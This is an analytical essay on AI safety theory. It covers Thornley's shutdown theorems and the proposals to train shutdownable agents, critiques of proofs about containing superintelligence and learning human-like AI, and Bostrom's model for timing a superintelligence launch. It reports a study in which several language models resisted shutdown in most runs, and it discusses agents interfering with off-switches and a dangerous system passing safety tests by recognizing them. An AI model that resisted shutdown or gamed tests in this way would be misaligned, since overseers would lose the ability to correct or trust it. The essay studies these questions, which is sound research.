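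That gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one, because improving one of two tied options always makes the agent prefer it. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

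Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and effort, which might be enough to deter the agent. Thornley's third theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to interfere. A useful agent has to be patient enough to prefer finding, say, 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. With some modest further assumptions, the same agent will give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it finding 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more.

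Developers might train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would violate the last condition in the table. Thornley doubts this is enough. The agent might learn to dislike only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to resist an unusually attractive opportunity, and he thinks nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility. That claim is about the current state of the science. Better methods for examining trained systems could prove it wrong, and the theorems would still hold.

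### Why both results can be true

The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected utility, so it has complete preferences and can meet all six conditions in the table. Yet when the client is reliable, it leaves the switch alone. The reason is that Thornley describes a setting in which the agent's action affects how likely a press is but not what happens given a press or no press.

The attic example breaks that rule if the client's preferences count as part of how things turn out. When the robot defers to an infallible client and she doesn't switch it off, her choice shows that the attic holds junk, so clearing it is worth 10. When the robot prevents her from switching it off, the fact that it stays on is no evidence of what the attic holds. There may still be treasures in it, so clearing it is worth only 4.

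Now suppose she decides by tossing a coin, so that her decision carries no information. Deferring is worth 2 and acting at once is worth 4, so the robot bypasses her, as Thornley's theorem implies. The robot and its goals are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether her use of the switch tracks what is good for her.

We would need further premises about real systems to conclude that the off-switch theorem is an important step towards "provably beneficial AI", as Russell has presented it, or that Thornley's theorems predict that AI systems will resist shutdown. Both results are more useful for the conditions they identify. The off-switch theorem identifies what has to hold for a robot to defer, and Thornley's theorems identify conditions that an agent can't all satisfy if it is to leave its shutdown button alone. Thornley recommends using his results this way, by asking of each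 condition whether a useful agent could violate it and whether doing so would keep the agent shutdownable.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's theorem about pressing the button leaves out the most important event, the request that the agent shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep running might change its mind when asked to shut down, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike defying a request regardless of the consequences, in which case it violates the condition of indifference to button manipulation.

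Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. He is right that this assumption needs a separate argument. But his point about evidence repeats the off-switch argument, so Carey's reply that an agent with the wrong values may learn nothing from a request to shut down applies here too.

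Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that they would soon be shut down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Nothing serious was at stake in the task, so the study provides little evidence about catastrophes, but it suggests that the effect of a request varies a great deal between systems.

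### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley proposes dropping completeness, so that the agent can have preferential gaps. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when comparing two short runs or two long ones, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one, so all 30 of the troublesome preferences would disappear.

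Most real actions could lead to runs of different lengths, so POST alone doesn't determine what the agent will do. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply what he calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each length is.

For example, suppose an agent that leaves the button alone has an equal chance of a short run, in which it finds 5 facts, and a long run, in which it finds 20. If it interferes with the button, it finds one fact fewer in either case, but the chance of a long run rises to 90%. An ordinary agent interferes, because that raises the expected number of facts from 12.5 to 17.5. A neutral agent ignores the change in the odds and leaves the button alone, because that gives it one more fact at either length.

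If resisting shutdown used no resources, the neutral agent would have no preference between resisting and not resisting, and might do either. Thornley's proposal therefore needs the bridge premise that resisting shutdown always uses some of an agent's resources. That is plausible, since almost everything takes some time or energy, but the theorem does not establish it.

Critics also doubt that gaps in an agent's preferences would last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, by binding or modifying themselves, because they otherwise miss out on gains. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers with theorems about how such agents can avoid strategies that are worse by their own preferences.

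Over a long series of choices, though, an agent that protects itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has turned down may start to behave as if its gaps were preferences. Participants in the debate call this trammelling. In a discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley replies that trammelling affects only gaps, and that the agent he proposes has no gap here because it already prefers not resisting to resisting. This is a good reply as long as resisting always has some downside for the agent.

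Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. The game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that extends it. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins, while a neutral agent is as likely to finish early as late. Adding more coins that the agent can reach in the longer game can make the loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

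A defender can answer that Thornley is trying to avoid an agent that extends its own run whenever doing so serves its goals, and that people who want a longer run can choose not to press the shutdown button. Some good is still lost when an agent could do more by working longer and nobody is there to arrange it. Whether to accept that loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments have not shown this to be likely enough.

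Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have begun to test whether training can produce such agents. Their reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages it to vary the length at random. Thorstad reports that agents trained this way on grids scored nearly as high as possible for both neutrality and usefulness. But the usefulness score compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a trajectory of that length, so it doesn't count the coins the agent missed by finishing early, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge.

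A designer could also give up assumptions other than completeness. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of a standard set of demands, including accepting shutdown, across a certain class of environments. It replaces the single function with several in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety functions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't fully know. It combines the off-switch game's uncertainty with Thornley's gaps and with utilities under which no quantity of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one.

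Strict priorities violate continuity, another of the conditions for expected utility maximization. An agent that puts safety strictly first will also give up any amount of useful work to make an already negligible risk slightly smaller, unless the designer sets a threshold below which a risk no longer counts.

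## Proofs that containing AI or learning human-like AI is computationally impossible

Designers can avoid the problem in Thornley's shutdown theorems by building an agent that violates one of his conditions. Two other papers use theoretical computer science to argue for limits that designers cannot avoid. One concludes that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine, and the other that nobody could feasibly create human-like AI by training it on examples of human behaviour. Each applies a theorem about a huge class of problems to one member of that class.

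The pattern is older than modern AI. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (from 1989) argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, and so are not machines. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) still cites this argument. The argument needs the bridge premise that mathematicians can tell whether the system in question is consistent, which Gödel did not prove.

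### The halting problem

A computer program either finishes, which computer scientists call halting, or runs for ever. A program that counts down from ten halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number doesn't. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they halt. Suppose a short program searches through all positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* above 2, and stops if it finds a case where *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that there is no such case, which would mean that the program never halts. Andrew Wiles proved him right in 1995, with a proof that took 129 pages.

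The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

The usual proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a perfect predictor. We can then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the predictor to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the predictor's output is yes and halts if the output is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the predictor's output says it will do. The predictor is wrong about Contrary, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

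A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer in every case, and undecidable otherwise. Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. For a single case, such as Fermat's program, a trivial algorithm that always prints "it never halts" gives the right answer. For other programs we may not know which answer is right, but Turing's theorem doesn't rule out finding out by studying the program.

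### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies this theorem to AI. The paper assumes that people could write perfectly reliable control rules in a precise programming language. It models a superintelligent machine as a program that receives data about the state of the world and acts on it. Containing the machine means blocking the program whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. The controller therefore needs a harm-checker that gives the right answer for every program and every input.

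To prove that no such checker exists, they use a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve one already known to be unsolvable. They describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program and an input for it, and does two things:

1. It runs the program on that input, in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone.
2. It then harms people.

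HaltHarm reaches the second step only if the first one finishes, so it does harm exactly when the program inside it halts. A perfect harm-checker could therefore determine whether any given program halts by checking whether HaltHarm would do harm with that program inside. The halting problem is unsolvable, so a perfect harm-checker is impossible. For example, the checker would have to prove Fermat's Last Theorem to establish that HaltHarm is harmless with Fermat's program inside.

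The proof is correct. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what a program does, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it plays legal chess. Garry Kasparov could still tell that Deep Blue did.

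### What a developer needs to know

The theorem implies only that no checker is right about every program and every input. This is a weaker claim than the title suggests, which is that every superintelligent machine would be beyond control. A developer only needs to know whether the one program it has chosen is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such questions get in practice. These are very simple theoretical computers that write as many symbols as possible on an endless tape before they halt. Among machines with five internal states, the record holder halted after 47,176,870 steps, but experts believed that about 40 others would never halt and could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record. The general problem is still undecidable. The episode supports both sides,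 since people did find the answer for every machine of that size, but only 35 years after the record holder was discovered.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs every day without proof that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and are rightly confident that it won't. They add that it is not obvious that this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence. This worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem applies equally to phone apps.

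They could give a better reply. HaltHarm is a single program, and the variety of its inputs makes it undecidable. They assume that a superintelligent machine could also run any program and would take in the whole state of the world. So a developer who has settled on one program might still face an undecidable question about what that program will do with future inputs.

However, some machines that can run any program are still easy to check for particular harms, because they don't behave like HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary computation and then performs a harmful step. For example, a website might let visitors run any code they like on a server connected only to the visitor's screen. No algorithm can determine which visitors' programs will halt, but it is easy to see that none of them will open the valves at a chemical plant.

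A controller can also intervene instead of predicting. It could let HaltHarm run and block the second step if the program ever reaches it. Operating systems similarly block a program's attempts to read another program's memory, without predicting whether it will ever make one. But the controller must be able to recognize a harmful action, which might be extremely difficult if a superintelligent system could disguise the action as good advice. This difficulty is a serious reason to doubt that containment would work, but it is unrelated to the halting problem.

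Another option is a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". It could approve any program that contains no harmful instruction, reject any that does harm in the first million steps of a simulation, and answer "unknown" about the rest. This checker always finishes and is never wrong. A controller that runs only approved programs will never run a harmful one, though it will refuse some harmless ones, such as HaltHarm with Fermat's program inside. The theorem implies that no improvement to the checker can eliminate all such refusals. This controller fails under the definition in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* because it doesn't allow every harmless program, but most people would say that it had contained the machine.

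Some critics point out that real computers have finite memory, which makes halting decidable. A computer with *b* bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. This is true but of little practical use, because even with only 1,000 bits, the number of steps has 302 digits.

### Proofs about particular programs

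A cautious controller is valuable only if it can approve programs that do something useful. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it could. They write that formal verification is available only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", as in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and have the world as its input.

Recent work has weakened the first half of that objection. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic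 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

This doesn't contradict Turing or Rice. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will crash, but Claude could still prove that these libraries won't. As EconoTimes describes them, the proofs even settle whether each program halts, since a program that exits has halted. Programmers wrote these libraries in ordinary general-purpose languages. Verification used to be rare much more because it took experts years than because of undecidability.

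Alfonseca and colleagues end with a cartoon in which people can't build an AI more powerful than the one they want to check, so they will "have to take its word for it". Proofs could help people avoid this, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker, a small verified program, will reject anything invalid. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read those lines or trust Claude to know that the proof is valid. If a superintelligent system designed its successor, people could demand a proof that the successor is safe.

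The difficulty lies in the specification, as it does for ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Unlike "does not harm people", "exits without crashing" has an exact definition in terms of a computer's memory. Even the library proofs apply only to a model of one type of processor and operating system, and a proof that an AI adviser is harmless would require a model of everyone who might act on its advice.

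Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming perfect rules and representing harm as a single instruction. The difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle to provably safe AI than the one they identified, because it arises even when a developer wants to check only one program.

### Learning to behave like a person

The second paper is about problems that are solvable in principle but would take too long. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, *n*. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps would process an input of size 100 in 10 microseconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nearly all experts believe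 that NP-hard problems are intractable.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to train an AI system to behave like a person. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the mind is a kind of computer. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and any learning method is allowed, even one that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, such that

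Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *n* is the length of its description, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two of them, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with some small but non-negligible probability.

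Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable. They rely on Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 proof that another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable. In that problem, one can draw examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, and has to work out whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

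Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples. If a perfect program exists, after enough attempts the method will very probably find one that beats guessing. If no program beats guessing, the method can't find one. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so it can't exist.

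Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys" that make large numbers of errors and do not approximate human behaviour. They extend this conclusion to capacities such as language and reasoning, and argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because fitting the pieces together would also be intractable. They accept that existing systems can seem impressively human, but expect the resemblance to disappear under rigorous tests. Their main concern is that psychologists who treat such systems as models of the mind will misunderstand the mind.

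### Guerzhoy's objection

Nothing in the proof is specific to people. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replaces human behaviour with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, and finds that the proof still works without other changes, even though neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same argument would show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, a trivial task.

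Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the symbol 𝒟, which is used with two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how likely people are to do various things in various situations. In the proof, 𝒟 can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof needs the second meaning because Perfect-vs-Chance covers all such distributions. But a method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on all of them.

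The theorem is true if 𝒟 can be anything, but then it is about learning arbitrary patterns, which computer scientists have known to be intractable since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues care about the case where 𝒟 is human behaviour, and they have not proved that learning it is intractable.

The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people who play chess follow its rules. The proof also covers distributions with no structure a learner could use, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data until it looks random.

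Guerzhoy compares the mistake to an error about satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. The general problem is NP-hard, but it is easy for formulas that consist only of conditions on two variables at a time, such as "A or B". A worst-case theorem establishes only that some formulas are hard, so anyone who wants to show that a particular formula is hard has to examine that formula. Similarly, Alfonseca and colleagues established only that, for any given checker, some programs defeat it.

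Van Rooij and colleagues defend their idealizations by arguing that Dr. Ingenia has an easier job than any real engineer, so the real problem must be at least as hard. This conclusion follows only if every idealization makes the job easier. Perfect data and a low standard of success do, but having to handle any distribution makes it much harder, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum difficulty for the real problem.

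### Attempts to repair the proof

One possible way to repair the proof is to find patterns in human behaviour that are intractable to learn. People can follow many kinds of instructions, so they could presumably compute a hash function by hand, and no feasible learner could predict the results from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would have to write down the intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, the pattern may be easy to learn. If they don't, the task is artificial, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret. Most algorithms that people carry out may also be well known, in which case the training data could contain code for them.

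A repaired proof would also have to define human-like behaviour exactly and account for inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best for all problems, but for each problem some method works well. Convolutional networks, for example, work well on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution gave them suitable biases. It doesn't follow that engineers can find such biases in a reasonable time, and Guerzhoy says he has not proved that human-like AI is feasible.

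Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, still call AI systems decoys that can't approximate human cognition and cite the 2024 paper in support, so their argument has the same gap. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) finds that other sceptical arguments, even those that can be formalized, are also far from proofs, usually because cognitive science isn't advanced enough or because a worst-case result doesn't cover the average case. It adds that formalizing these arguments is still worthwhile because doing so exposes their hidden assumptions. This is certainly true of AI-by-Learning, since Guerzhoy could hardly have found the double meaning of 𝒟 if van Rooij and colleagues had argued only in prose.

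### What current AI systems can show

No AI system, however capable, could refute a theorem about learning arbitrary patterns. Evidence from real systems bears on the bridge premise that human behaviour is one of the intractable patterns. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) draws a similar distinction. AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the practical benefits that people would expect if every problem with quickly checkable solutions were also quick to solve, but this doesn't settle the mathematical question of whether all such problems are quick to solve.

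That evidence counts against van Rooij and colleagues because they set such a low standard. Suppose the situation is a written question and the behaviour is a reply of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible replies, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if a person might give any of a trillion trillion of them, the probability of picking one of these at random is only about 10⁻²⁷⁷. A chatbot that gives a plausible reply once in a thousand attempts does vastly better than that. It is therefore very hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem".

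They could answer that intractability is about growth, so systems may do well in simple situations and fail in more complex ones. No finite number of tests can rule this out. But then the theorem doesn't imply that a system will fail at any particular level of complexity, including the highest that people deal with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point about complexity theory in general, which mostly describes how fully general solutions behave in the limit. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, adds that arguments from complexity to weak AI leave out the option of using more resources and the large benefits that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

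Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that good performance doesn't show that a system works like a person. Most benchmarks test whether an answer is right, not whether a human would have given it. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days as steps toward Fermat's Last Theorem, which shows great ability but is very unlike how a person behaves.

The same distinction limits what even a repaired theorem could show. The formal problem asks only for behaviour that people might show, yet Van Rooij and colleagues write about "human-like or human-level" AI as if one proof covered both. A chess program that beats every grandmaster may be a poor imitation of a human player. Dr. Ingenia also has only examples of human behaviour to learn from, while the developers of a mathematical system can train it on a proof checker's output. An AI system could therefore be a bad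 model of the human mind and still be better than any human at mathematics.

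## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Many readers have taken a recent model of Bostrom's to be about what people should do, unlike the proofs about containing AI and learning human-like behaviour, which are about what people can do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent systems might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom calculates how high a risk of extinction superintelligence could carry and still raise people's life expectancy, and how long they should wait for that risk to fall.

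### Only people now alive

Bostrom chooses a person-affecting perspective before doing any mathematics. Here, that means only the interests of people who already exist count. From an impersonal perspective, the interests of future people would count too, including those who will never exist if things go badly. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because some eight billion people would die early, not because nobody would come after them.

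Bostrom measures how well people's lives go by their length and quality. He leaves out considerations he calls arcane, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether AI systems could have moral status. He thinks these are important but would obscure some simpler points.

### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, they have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

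(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Even at a 90% risk of death, people could expect 140 more years on average, because a few very long lives outweigh many short ones.

The general version uses yearly death rates, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and weights for the quality of life, *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after. Launching is better than never launching if

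*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence extends life expectancy only to 60 years and life gets no better, the threshold falls to 33%.

These averages assume that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people got it and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it, a successful launch would raise average life expectancy by about four and a half hours.

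### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is when to launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it steadily, so that a launch after *t* years carries a risk of *p*₀e^(−*rt*). If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105. Life expectancy is then

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

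To find the best date, set the slope of E(*t*) to zero. Writing P for the risk at the moment of launch, this gives

*r* × P = *m*₀ × (1 − P) − *m*₁

The left side is what a little more waiting gains, which is the speed at which the risk is falling. The right side is what it costs. People die at the rate *m*₀ while they wait, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − P at a very long life. The small term *m*₁ makes up for the ordinary life that people enjoy in the meantime. Solving for P gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

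P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

The best waiting time is the time the risk takes to fall to P*, which is (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/P*). If the risk is already below P*, the best time to launch is now.

Take a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting through the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points. In the same year, 2.5% of people die, each of whom had about an even chance of being saved, so the cost is only a little over one point. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it and costs more, because a launch would now be more likely to succeed. The two sides balance at

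P* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 0.19

The risk reaches 19% after 9.4 years, which matches the table of results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Life expectancy at the outset is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with the best-timed launch. About a fifth of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes during the wait.

The formula reproduces all but one of the table's other entries. A commenter on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, reran the calculation and found that if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not the 14.3 in the table. The 14.3 looks like a copying error, since it is the correct entry in the next column.

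The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect. The table shows what happens at different speeds when the starting risk is 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

When progress is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so people should launch at once despite the danger. When progress is very fast, they should wait until the risk is tiny, which doesn't take long. The longest waits are at intermediate speeds, and with a starting risk of 50% they reach at most about 9.6 years. The first row is equivalent to the now-or-never model, since nobody gains by waiting if the risk never falls.

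If people ran the model again a year later, the recommended wait would be one year shorter, because the threshold stays at 19% while the risk falls towards it. One critic had suspected that the wait would be the same each time, so that the launch would never come.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one after another. He first applies a discount rate of 3% a year, which halves the value of a year of life about every 23 years into the future. He next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Finally, he gives each additional year of life less value the more years someone already has, using a curve that health economists have fitted to people's choices. On that curve, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much.

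Each row of the table below keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's and assume a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The break-even risks follow from his formulas if the only choice is to launch now or never.

| Assumption added | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
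| Life twice as good after the launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing returns | 61% | 8.4 years |

The 97% figure is much less robust than the wait. Discounting alone cuts it by more than half, because 1,400 years of life are then worth only 1.8 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. The 97% therefore holds only in the version of the model where a year of life in the thirtieth century matters as much as next year.

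Bostrom writes that such checks shift the recommendations "without overturning the basic result", which he takes to be that the best delays are modest unless the risk is very high. That is true of this case, but less so when safety research is slow. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is zero in the original model, 29 years with discounting, zero again once life after the launch is twice as good, and 4.4 years with diminishing returns. If progress is 0.1% a year, the recommended wait with discounting is 142 years. This is an odd result because the model counts only benefits to people now alive, and hardly any of them would live that long. It arises because the model assumes the same yearly chance of dying at every age, which leaves about 3% of them alive after 142 years.

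A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch, depending on how much life improves afterward. If life gets no better, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait in the main case from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Raising the assumed life expectancy after a successful launch above 1,400 years has little effect on the best wait. A commenter objected that this figure looked arbitrary, and that a million or a billion years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number somewhat arbitrarily, but answered that even a billion years would not have that effect in his fuller models. Nor would it in the simple timing model, where even immortality would shorten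 the wait in the main case only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because a larger gain makes it more important both to survive until the launch and for the launch to succeed. Lowering the figure has a larger effect. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait would be 19.5 years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. With the same risk and rate of progress, it is about four months away for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years away for someone with 60. Bostrom infers that people who are old, sick or living bad lives have reason to want an earlier launch than others do. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier date.

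### A pause at the end, and tests

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a system capable of superintelligence from any pause between building it and deploying it. He assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the real system to study, then slows as they use up the easier improvements. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years before deploying the system. In many scenarios it is also better to build the system sooner, so that the period of rapid safety progress starts earlier.

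The slogan follows largely from the assumption that safety research goes fastest once the system exists. The assumption is plausible, because researchers can test a system only once they have it. But if most of the useful work had to happen before anyone built a dangerous system, for example because its goals could not be changed afterwards, then developing the system more slowly would be optimal under the same mathematics.

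The last version adds safety tests. The developer does not know the risk at first and treats seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely, with an average of 50%. Whenever research has reduced the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If we ignore the research done in the meantime, one pass would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. Under the best plan, the launch date then depends on the test results, and the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing.

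This is a sensible way to think about testing, but it assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail. A dangerous system that recognized the tests might behave well to pass them. Bostrom stresses a different condition, that decision-makers must be willing to change what they do in response to the results.

### The same equation with another death rate

Most earlier models of this kind took the impersonal perspective. Bostrom summarizes two of them in a footnote. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against a background risk that builds up while people wait. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If "safety" means the chance that the launch succeeds, this is Bostrom's condition without the small term *m*₁.

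The two models differ in which dangers of waiting they include. Bostrom's includes mainly disease and old age, which kill 2.5% of people a year. Someone who cares about the survival of humanity would count only the risks that threaten everyone, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose those add up to 0.1% a year, and the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. With the same algebra and assumptions about AI as Bostrom's, it is then better to wait until the launch risk is below 1%, which takes about 38 years instead of nine.

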